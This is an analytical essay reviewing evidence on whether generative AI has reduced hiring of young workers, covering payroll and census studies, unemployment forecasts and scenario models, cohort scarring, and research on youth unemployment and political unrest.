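The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed almost everywhere, but hiring of young workers has slowed more in the occupations most exposed to AI. If firms were dismissing juniors, departures of young workers from those occupations should have risen, but they slowed at least as much as elsewhere. Pay hardly diverged, although the records cover only base salary, not bonuses or shares.

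Some of the detail suggests that AI is involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, publishes data on the work tasks people bring to it, and separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they use Claude as an aid. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks is common. An occupation one standard deviation above average on this measure had about 10% less employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. Where people mostly use Claude as an aid, young people's employment did not fall in this way, and workers in their forties did slightly better. The fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations was also sharpest, at about 19%, in the states with the highest Claude use per person. Those states probably also have more software and finance firms, so I put more weight on the difference between occupations.

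### What the payroll study's authors concede

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and they list several reasons for caution.

Exposed occupations were on an unusual path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative gain peaked in mid-2020, and the most exposed fifth has since lost about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 reversed the pandemic gain, returning relative employment to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A return to normal therefore cannot explain the further 17-point fall, but the decline was already under way and could have continued without ChatGPT.

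Differences in education are harder to account for. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The larger figures are closer to the truth if AI is good at what universities teach, because controlling for education then removes some of AI's own effect. The smaller figures are closer if something else has hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic.

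The payroll records also differ from national surveys. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers gained 25 points on the least exposed in the survey but lost 7 in the ADP records. Recent changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Young people whom banks and software firms no longer hire may also be finding office work in schools, hospitals and government, which would make the national loss much smaller than 19%.

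Estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's total employment still point the same way. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after improvements to the data.

### Government records and two earlier recessions

Government records cover far more employers than ADP's sample, but they sort workers by industry rather than occupation. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses them to track employment among people aged 22 to 24 in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. Most of the decline came from a drop in hiring, and the association between AI exposure and falling employment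 appears in most sectors.

The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employers had fewer of them. A firm that hires 20 juniors a year into a group of 100 has a hiring rate of 20%. If the group shrinks to 80 and the firm hires 16, the rate is still 20%, but the firm is hiring four fewer juniors a year.

The same records go back more than two decades, and Meng and Chen (2026) used them in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* to check whether the recent pattern is unusual. Their method, called a triple difference, starts with the change in young people's employment in exposed industries and subtracts the change in their employment in other industries, which removes whatever affected all young people equally. The remainder might still reflect problems in exposed industries that affected workers of all ages, so they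 do the same calculation for people aged 35 to 44 and subtract that result from the young group's.

From 2022 to the end of 2025, young people's log employment fell by 0.143 in AI-exposed industries and rose by 0.082 in others, a difference of −0.225. For older workers the difference was −0.047. Subtracting the older workers' difference from the young people's gives −0.178, a relative fall of about 16%. (Small changes in logarithms are close to percentage changes.) The table shows the same calculation for two earlier recessions and their aftermath, using the industries most exposed to AI today.

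| Change in log employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

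The bottom row is nearly the same for 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed. Industries exposed to AI today evidently cut back on entry-level workers in earlier downturns too, so a triple difference of this size is weak evidence that AI was the cause.

The other rows are less alike. In both earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, while in the recent one they seem to have gained a few. There has also been no recession since 2022. Meng and Chen calculated the same figure for 30 three-year windows outside the 2008 recession, and nearly all of them fell between −0.084 and +0.083, well short of −0.178. So something unusual has happened to beginners in these industries while the economy was growing. The cause might be AI, or it might be a hiring slump as severe as a recession for people who do not yet have a job.

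Meng and Chen also shuffled the AI-exposure labels at random among industries within the same broad sector, and about one shuffle in eight gave a result as large as the real one. It is therefore hard to tell whether the result comes from exposure to AI or from being in a sector such as finance.

Meng and Chen also ran the comparison on the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, which records occupations and runs to September 2026. For people aged 22 to 25, the estimate is close to zero until July 2025 and −0.127 from then on. That calculation counts every worker equally. When they instead give every combination of occupation and state equal weight, however few people work in it, the estimate shrinks to −0.020, which could easily be chance. The result from the government records holds under the same change.

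The figure that counts workers is more relevant to politics, because political effects depend on how many people are affected. The difference between the two figures suggests either that the decline is uneven across exposed occupations or that the survey, which reaches few young workers in any one occupation, is too noisy to tell. In the survey, the number of young people employed in exposed occupations hardly changed, while the number employed elsewhere grew by about 8%. The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a job was 72.3% in 2022 and 72.0% in the latest period. If AI is hurting young Americans, it has so far mostly changed which jobs they get, so the grievance to look for is underemployment.

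There is less evidence from Europe. According to *What is really happening to jobs*, a research survey from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Bouke Klein Teeselink found a similar drop in the hiring of exposed young workers in Britain, beginning in 2022. Meng and Chen report that employers in France have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in exposed jobs, but have ended fewer of those contracts too. They also cite a Swedish study in which Lodefalk and colleagues warn that seniority rules can make any staff cuts fall on the newest workers, with or without AI.

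### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

All of the studies above infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do. Two large studies took a more direct approach, identifying which firms use AI and checking whether those firms hire fewer beginners, and they reached opposite results.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tracked employment at more than 280,000 American firms using the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Then it fell at adopters, by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters. Senior employment did not show a similar fall. The fall in junior employment came mostly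 from reduced hiring, and the juniors already at adopters became less likely to leave. It was largest among graduates of middle-ranking universities and smaller among those of the most and least prestigious.

The paper also has evidence on how this happened. At adopting firms, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs after 2023, but not in those for senior ones. This helps explain why firms might hire fewer juniors even though, in experiments, AI usually helps beginners most. SIEPR reports that novices at one call centre resolved 30% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. But if AI takes over some junior tasks and speeds up the rest, a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer juniors, unless it gives them work that seniors used to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of firms doing so.

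The adopters employ only about 16% of the workers in the data. If they employ the same share of juniors, a 9% fall at those firms would lower overall junior employment by less than 1.5%, far too little to explain the shortfall in the payroll records. AI could explain more of the shortfall only if many other firms were using AI, or cutting back because of it, without advertising for specialists. Firms that advertise such jobs are also larger and had been adding senior staff faster since 2015, so they may differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring.

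In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of their hours and pay. Denmark is a good place to study because employers there can hire and fire about as cheaply as in the United States, and workers use chatbots about as much. The study found that using a chatbot had no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and its estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

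They did find that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI was falling in Denmark, as in America. But it fell both at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at those that did not, and hiring and departures did not differ between the two. This is the best evidence against blaming AI, because if AI were the cause, employment should have fallen more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

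The Danish result may not be final. The data end in December 2024, and the American shortfall has widened since. Most Danish employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots in some form, leaving few non-adopters for comparison. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. A firm can also stop hiring before it adopts any AI tools.

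Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that US firms hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work, since junior employment started falling within months of ChatGPT's release, when it was too early for AI to have replaced much work. If dismissing people is costly, a manager who expects software to do a junior's job in two years has a reason not to hire the junior now. Firms that overestimated AI would eventually have to start hiring again. The graduates they turned away would have missed out on jobs because of a mistaken forecast, and could reasonably blame AI.

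Employers are also changing the tasks in the jobs they advertise. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to rate the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, the advertised work shifted away from tasks that AI can do. About half of the shift came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 40% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, which an exposure score fixed in 2023 does not capture.

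### Young people without degrees

Ozimek and Goldschlag (2026) found that the share of 22- to 25-year-olds with a job had fallen for those with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without. Leaving out students made little difference. If AI were the main cause, employment should have fallen more among graduates, since AI is best at office work. The two economists think graduates seem to be doing worse than others only because unemployment rates leave out the many young people without degrees who have stopped looking for work.

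AI could have replaced some jobs that need no degree, for example in call centres. But customer service representatives made up only 2.7% of employed people in this age group, and data entry workers 0.2%. If AI had eliminated a third of both, the age group would have lost about 1% of its jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that AI-exposed occupations with few graduates lost young workers while the least exposed ones grew, so AI may well be hurting non-graduates too, but it cannot be the main reason that so few of them are working.

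The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) relates young people's employment to five factors, including the number of job openings and the demand for workers with AI skills, from April 2023, when the job market was at its strongest, to December 2025. The fall in openings accounts for the largest part of the deterioration. Unemployment among recent graduates rose by 2 percentage points. The decline in openings predicts a rise of 2.2 points and the demand for AI skills a rise of 1.7, while the shrinking of manufacturing predicts a decrease.

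These numbers are an imperfect measure of job losses, because an advertisement that asks for AI skills is not a job that AI has replaced. If some firms advertise less because they use AI, the study attributes that drop to the business cycle. Still, its conclusion fits the other evidence fairly well. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, published by the Dallas Fed, also found that employment fell with AI exposure only among younger workers, and judged the effect on total unemployment to be slight.

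### Interest rates, overhiring, remote work and outsourcing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher borrowing costs make firms cautious about hiring, and new hires are the easiest cost to avoid. Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute the AI explanation on these grounds. According to SIEPR, theirs is one of two papers that date the decline in hiring for AI-exposed occupations to between the first rate rise and ChatGPT's release.

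Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. When they control for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths hardly changes, from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, mainly reflects industries that make goods, and does not distinguish young workers from old, so it could easily miss what happened to junior office workers in 2022.

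Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger find no sign that juniors at firms that adopted AI are more sensitive to rate changes than juniors elsewhere. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that, after controlling for changes at each firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so they now attribute part of the earlier fall to other causes. It seems likely that interest rates caused some of the early fall and that AI has mattered more since 2024, when the models had improved and more firms were using them.

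A related explanation is that technology firms overhired during the pandemic. Employment in the sector grew sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since, but only about 10% of young American graduates work in it, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate is essentially unchanged when they leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. These results also count against blaming a 2022 change in American tax law that stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Firms in other sectors may have overhired office staff too, but then the decline should have stopped once the pandemic gains were gone, and it has continued for more than three years.

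Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Beginners learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home gains less from hiring them. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can do, and the shift to remote work and the spread of AI came within three years of each other. Lambert and Schindler studied online profiles and job advertisements and found that much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for remote work.

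Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the payroll records, and the gap shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, the occupations exposed to AI also did worse. The two teams use different data and define a junior differently, one by the seniority of the job and the other by age, and nobody has yet worked out which difference explains the disagreement. The effects of remote work and AI may also be connected, since firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

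Brynjolfsson and colleagues also conclude from the evidence on bank tellers and receptionists that outsourcing cannot be the only cause. Jobs that can be done from home could also be done from abroad, but tellers and receptionists have to work on site. The researchers did not count jobs that moved abroad, so outsourcing could still explain part of the fall in programming and customer support.

### What data would settle the matter

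Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequently updated records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. These would show whether young people who miss out at large firms are finding similar work at small ones, which the ADP sample cannot show. To identify the cause, economists would also need to know which firms use AI, for what, and since when. ADP removes firms' names from the records it shares, so researchers cannot match them to information on AI use.

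Meng and Chen would add data on whether employers advertised a post, whether they replaced a junior who left, and why jobs ended. They want the use of AI recorded before those decisions to show which came first. Denmark is closest to having such data, since it can already link workers' answers about AI to official records. A new round of the Danish survey covering 2025 and 2026 would test whether the null result still holds with better AI models.

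The recovery in vacancies at American finance and professional firms offers a rougher test. If those firms expand and the shortfall in entry-level hiring keeps growing, interest rates and overhiring will be much less plausible explanations.

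## How large could the shock become?

In the American payroll records, the employment shortfall is about 19%, while unemployment among all workers is still only about 4%. The second claim in the chain, that the losses become a grievance shared by a large group, depends on how large the losses grow and how long they last. Forecasts vary widely, partly because they cover different groups of people and partly because some assume much faster adoption of AI by firms.

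### Two warnings

The best-known forecast comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

Losing half of entry-level office jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to the range Amodei forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, puts the share of American workers in office jobs at about 62%, broadly defined to include teachers and nurses. If, for illustration, a tenth of those jobs were entry-level, losing half of the entry-level ones would eliminate about 3% of all jobs. Unemployment would then rise from 4% to about 7%, even if nobody who lost a job found other work. To reach 10% this way, a fifth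 of office jobs would have to be entry-level, and again nobody could find other work. Amodei's range therefore assumes that AI also takes many jobs from experienced workers, and the payroll records show no sign of that yet.

*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how his message had softened by May 2026. In a policy essay that June, Amodei wrote that large and lasting job losses were quite possible even if governments and firms tried to limit the harm, and that they might be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), describes the essay and also cites Business Insider's explanation for the milder tone across the industry, which is that AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Most recently, in November, Amodei's warning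 was that AI could replace some entry-level office jobs within five years, according to *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026). If those five years start now, his deadline has moved from 2030 to 2031.

Anthropic's own economists have been looking for early signs of a shock. They said a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" would mean unemployment doubling from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, which had not happened by March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In July, Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's forecast for 2030 could still prove correct.

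Senator Mark Warner's forecast is steeper but covers only recent graduates. In November 2025 he said their unemployment rate could reach 25% within two to three years (Fore, 2025, *Unemployment could hit 25% among recent grads and trigger ‘unprecedented’ social disruption*). He gave no calculation. Fore puts the rate at the time at 9.3%, far above any of the New York Fed's recent figures. The New York Fed's rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, almost a year into Warner's forecast. The article also quotes Senator Josh Hawley saying that "experts project" unemployment of 10–20% within five years, which matches Amodei's range, though the quote doesn't name him.

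### What economists expect, and what a model implies

Economists expect a much smaller shock. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI at companies and think tanks, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030, defined as AI surpassing all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers at no greater cost. Even in that case, they forecast unemployment of only 6%.

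The unemployment rate would leave out much of the damage because it excludes people who leave the labour force. In the rapid case, the economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results. The institute counts each point as 2.76 million people, so the fall would mean nearly 10 million fewer workers and jobseekers. Ageing explains part of that. The economists attributed about half of the longer-run decline through 2050 to AI.

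Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, and they may not be typical, but their disagreements are still informative. Their long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, found something similar among more than 100 American economists and labour market experts, who mostly expected unemployment to stay fairly low but had no settled view of AI.

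Korinek and colleagues use a model to work out what three sets of assumptions would mean for the start of 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. The model multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of that work for which people use it. In the extreme scenario these are 50% and 60%, so AI is involved in 30% of all work. A further assumption divides this into work that AI takes over and work where it helps a person. As AI takes over more, firms in the model need fewer office workers. Pay is slow to fall, so firms leave vacancies unfilled and then dismiss people. Those people look for jobs elsewhere, but a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. Unemployment rises by the number who are still searching.

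| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Fall in office employment since mid-2026 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 21.5% |
| Unemployment among office workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range. That scenario also has the economy growing 15% a year and assumes that AI creates no new office tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

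The model does not distinguish workers by age. It spreads new workers across office jobs, other jobs and unemployment in proportion to the size of each, so beginners fare no worse than anyone else. But so far firms have cut back mainly on beginners. If they made the whole 3.9% cut in the substantial scenario that way, and a tenth of office jobs are entry-level, about four in ten of those entry-level jobs would disappear while overall unemployment rose only to 4.6%. Entry-level losses close to those Amodei warned of could therefore happen without the high unemployment he also warned of, and they would barely show in national statistics.

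Public expectations are closer to the middle scenario than to the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and fed their answers into the model. The typical answers imply unemployment of around 5% by 2030, and about one respondent in ten gave answers that match the extreme scenario. The typical respondent thought a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search.

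The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts AI capabilities, not employment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

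Such AI would cause mass unemployment only if firms adopted it quickly. Suppose AI could do all office work by 2030 but people used it for only a fifth of that work. By Korinek and colleagues' method, it would be involved in about 12% of the economy's tasks, the same as in the substantial scenario. If people used it for three-fifths, the figure would be 37%, well above the extreme scenario. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI at all, according to Census Bureau figures that the paper cites. Past technologies have taken decades to spread, but AI that can do a researcher's job might spread faster because it could also do much of the work of installing itself in a firm.

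### From lost jobs to an unemployment rate

It takes only a short calculation to see what Warner's 25% would require. The rise in a group's unemployment rate is roughly

s × d × (1 − r)

where s is the share of the group who would normally work in exposed occupations, d is the employment shortfall, and r is the share of those who miss out who find other work.

In the payroll records, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in exposed occupations when ChatGPT came out. That figure includes people without degrees, and the sample overrepresents exposed jobs, so the table below also uses 40%. The values of r are illustrative. The last column starts from the 5.7% unemployment rate that the New York Fed reported for recent graduates in June 2026.

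| In exposed occupations (s) | Find other work (r) | Rise if d is 19% | Rise if d is 50% | d needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 70% | 3.2 points | 8.6 points | impossible |
| 57% | 30% | 7.6 points | 20.0 points | 48% |
| 40% | 70% | 2.3 points | 6.0 points | impossible |
| 40% | 30% | 5.3 points | 14.0 points | 69% |

Of 100 young workers, 57 would normally be in exposed occupations. The 19% shortfall in the first row means that about 11 of those 57 are not. Seven or eight of the 11 find something else, and about three are unemployed.

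If 70% of those who miss out find other work, graduate unemployment would reach only about 23% with the higher value of s, or 18% with the lower one, even if every exposed job disappeared. Reaching Warner's figure of 25% would require a shortfall of half or more, with most of those affected finding no other work. At its recent pace of four points a year, the shortfall would take more than seven years to reach 48%, and Warner allowed three at most. Using Fore's 9.3% as the starting unemployment rate instead of 5.7% lowers the required shortfall only to 39%.

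r falls as more people lose their jobs, because other occupations can absorb a few people more easily than many. The Anthropic scenarios illustrate this. In the substantial scenario, office work loses jobs equal to about 2.3% of the labour force and unemployment rises by 0.8 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the displaced have found other work by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the loss is about 13% and unemployment rises by 8 points, so only a little over a third have found other work. The rows of the table with a low r are therefore more relevant if the shortfall becomes very large.

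For now r seems to be high, since the share of all Americans aged 22 to 25 with a job has hardly changed since 2022. But many of those displaced could have ended up in worse jobs. If 57% of young workers are in exposed occupations, the shortfall is 19% and r is 70%, nearly 8 in every 100 young workers would be doing other work instead of the office jobs they would have had. Yet underemployment among graduates has risen only slightly in three years. Either the true shortfall is smaller than 19%, as the calculation that allows for people switching occupations suggests, or many graduates have found professional work that AI affects less.

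The formula also leaves out falling demand. People without wages spend less, so cafés and shops that would have hired a jobless graduate may be cutting staff too. The Anthropic model also excludes this effect, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The formula doesn't count competition from older workers either. At 11.9% unemployment, about 20 million Americans would be out of work, many with years of office experience, and employers could choose them over new graduates. Both omissions make the estimates too low. On the other hand, some people who can't find jobs go back to university or stop looking, which lowers the unemployment rate, and cheaper office work may create new kinds of jobs.

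### What a bad start costs

Most people who graduate into a slump eventually find work, but they earn less for years than people who graduated in better times. Economists call this cohort scarring and measure it by comparing classes that graduated when unemployment was high with classes that graduated when it was low.

*The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (Kahn, 2010) followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of national unemployment in the year they graduated, they earned 6–7% less at first and still earned about 2.5% less fifteen years later. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) linked Canadian university records to data on graduates' earnings and employers. A recession that raised unemployment by five percentage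 points cut new graduates' earnings by about 9%. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten.

The Canadian loss is less than 2% per point of unemployment, so the two estimates of the initial loss differ by a factor of more than three. The Canadian estimate deserves more weight because the study covered far more people. If its 9% loss shrinks steadily over ten years, it adds up to a little under half a year's pay. That is a real loss, but on its own it seems unlikely to cause a revolution. Losses also varied widely. The most advantaged Canadian graduates recovered quickly, while some of the least advantaged never fully did.

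Graduates in that study started at firms that paid less and recovered by moving to better ones as the economy improved. Several weak years in a row would interfere with that recovery. Suppose 60 people in each graduating class want an office job, and employers normally have 60 openings for them. In a weak year they have 45, and in a recovery year they have 65. One weak year leaves 15 people waiting, and three recovery years clear the queue. Five weak years in a row leave 75 people waiting, and the queue takes fifteen years to clear. If employers prefer the newest graduates, as they often do, people who graduated at 22 in the first weak year could be 42 before they get an office job. If AI has permanently reduced the number of beginners that firms need, the recovery years never come. The scarring studies offer little evidence about that case because the slumps they examined all ended.

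A long shock also affects more people. If 11% of the roughly two million Americans who graduate each year missed out on office work, as in the first row of the table, that would be 220,000 people from one graduating class and more than a million from five. The larger group would be much easier to organise, or to campaign for, than those from a single class.

But relative deprivation depends on what people expected, and expectations can change. Students chose computer science during the boom, but someone who starts university in 2028, after several years of bad news, may choose nursing instead, or may never count on a job at a bank. If so, later classes would increase the number of people affected but would be less disappointed than the first ones, and anger might peak well before the losses do.

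## Does youth unemployment cause unrest?

The third claim in the chain is that a shared grievance leads to protest or votes. Researchers have studied for decades whether unemployment leads to political violence, mostly in poor countries and often in countries already at war, because aid agencies wanted to know whether jobs would keep young men out of armed groups. Some of the studies count unemployed people of all ages, and none concerns jobs lost to AI. They also relate unemployment directly to violence without measuring grievance, so they test the second and third claims together.

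### Telling cause from effect

Even if countries with more jobless young people also have more violence, that would not show that joblessness causes the violence. Wars close factories, scare off investors and block roads, so the fighting may cause the unemployment, which economists call reverse causation. A third factor may also cause both. For example, if the price of a country's main export collapses, people lose their jobs and the government may run out of money to pay its police.

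Economists try to get around both problems with an instrument, something that changes unemployment but affects violence in no other way. *Identifying the Effect of Unemployment on Crime*, a study of ordinary crime, uses military contracts in each American state from 1970 to 1993. A state that loses contracts loses jobs, for reasons probably unrelated to its crime rate. If a cut in contracts raises unemployment by two percentage points and burglaries then rise by 6%, each point of unemployment raises burglary by 3%, provided the contracts affect burglary only through jobs. The calculation ignores every other change in unemployment, including any that crime itself caused. The paper found that unemployment had large effects on property crime and on some violent crimes.

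An instrument fails if it affects the outcome other than through unemployment. If the same cuts also sent thousands of young soldiers out of the state, their departure might change the burglary rate, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that change to unemployment. Statistical tests cannot rule out every such possibility, so the reader has to judge whether the instrument is believable.

### Comparing countries

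Azeng and Yogo have used this approach on developing countries twice, and their conclusion was weaker the second time. *Youth Unemployment and Political Instability in Selected Developing Countries* (Azeng and Yogo, 2013) covered 24 countries from 1980 to 2010 and found that higher youth unemployment significantly raised the risk of political instability. *Youth Unemployment, Education and Political Instability* (Azeng and Yogo, 2015) covered 40 countries from 1991 to 2009. Its main outcome was a score for the severity of civil and ethnic conflict in each country and year. The score is zero in peacetime, and in this sample it averaged 0.7 and never exceeded 9.

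In the study's basic estimate, a ten-point rise in its unemployment measure raises the score by 0.6. The estimate is positive in every version, but it ranges from 0.25 to 1.7 depending on the other controls, and the study concludes that the relationship is not robust. Growth, inflation and inequality affect both unemployment and conflict, so the study suggests that youth unemployment may be "a symptom rather than the illness". Schooling weakens the effect of unemployment in most versions but strengthens it in one.

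Their data have other weaknesses. The 2015 paper uses the share of all unemployed people who are aged 15 to 24, which averaged 47%, rather than the youth unemployment rate. If a country has 100 unemployed people, 47 of them young, and 20 older workers then lose their jobs, the share falls to 39% although no young person has found work. The instrument, the population of a country's largest cities, is also doubtful because big cities may make unrest easier whether or not people have jobs. Turchin's formula, for example, treats city living as a direct source of pressure.

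Azeng and Yogo also looked at coups. They found no effect on successful coups and an unreliable effect on failed ones. Judging from their averages, the 421 country-years in the sample contained only three successful coups and seven failed ones, too few to support a conclusion either way.

Other researchers have studied youth bulges, which are unusually large shares of young people in the adult population, instead of youth unemployment. The political scientist Henrik Urdal estimated in 2006 that each extra percentage point in the youth share raises the risk of armed conflict by more than 4%, according to Azeng and Yogo. Where people aged 15 to 24 make up over 35% of adults, the risk is two and a half times that of countries with an age structure like the rich world's. In 2000, 44 developing countries had a share of 35% or more, while the median for developed countries was 15%. Urdal's result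 therefore gives ageing rich countries little reason to expect a war, and it does not show whether the young people had jobs.

*The role of youth bulge on political instability* (2022) uses data on more than 100 countries from 1984 to 2019. A youth bulge was associated with more instability, especially where unemployment was high. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and in the Middle East and North Africa, moving towards democracy strengthened this effect further if the youth population and unemployment stayed large. This is evidence against the idea that democracy protects a country from instability linked to youth unemployment. However, the instability data are analysts' ratings of country risk from the International Country Risk Guide, not counts of riots. Democracies also allow protests that a dictatorship would stop, so some of the extra instability may be such protests.

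### Can anyone count the jobless?

The economist Christopher Cramer thinks such comparisons rest on very little data. In *Unemployment and Participation in Violence* (Cramer, 2010), a background paper for the World Bank, he writes that only eight African countries could calculate an unemployment rate from a survey meant to represent the whole nation, and almost none could follow it over time. Sudan, Somalia, Liberia and Mozambique, which all had major wars, had no employment data. Myanmar had a single estimate, from 1990, for a conflict that lasted more than 40 years and killed 300,000 people in battle.

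He found no pattern in the cases where he could compare unemployment with violence. In the five years before fighting broke out, unemployment rose in Egypt and Algeria and fell in Macedonia and Thailand.

He also doubts that the usual definition of unemployment makes sense in a poor country. Where the state pays no benefits, hardly anyone can afford to go without work while looking for a job. Most poor people have some kind of work, and much of it is so badly paid and humiliating that an armed group could recruit as easily among workers as among the unemployed. His best evidence is from the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army that seldom paid its members. In one set of court records, 57% of its fighters had been working before they joined, and many had earned more than the national average. A laptop captured from one unit listed 195 fighters, none of whom had reported being unemployed.

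The records show that employed people join rebellions. Finding out whether jobless people are more likely to join would also require knowing how many Colombians of the same age and district had work. If 80% of them did, a force in which 57% had been working would have recruited disproportionately from people without jobs.

Random errors in measuring unemployment usually make its estimated effect look smaller, so they are more likely to obscure a real link than to create a false one. However, the missing data are not random. Liberia and Sierra Leone, which both had long civil wars in the 1990s, supply one observation each to Azeng and Yogo's later paper. Costa Rica, which has no army, supplies 18, and Latin America and the Caribbean supply over 60% of the total. Researchers can learn little from such a sample about why countries fall into civil war.

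Surveys of districts within one country, and experiments that give work to some people and not others, avoid much of Cramer's objection. The objection is also much weaker for rich countries, which measure unemployment every month and pay benefits that let some people go without work.

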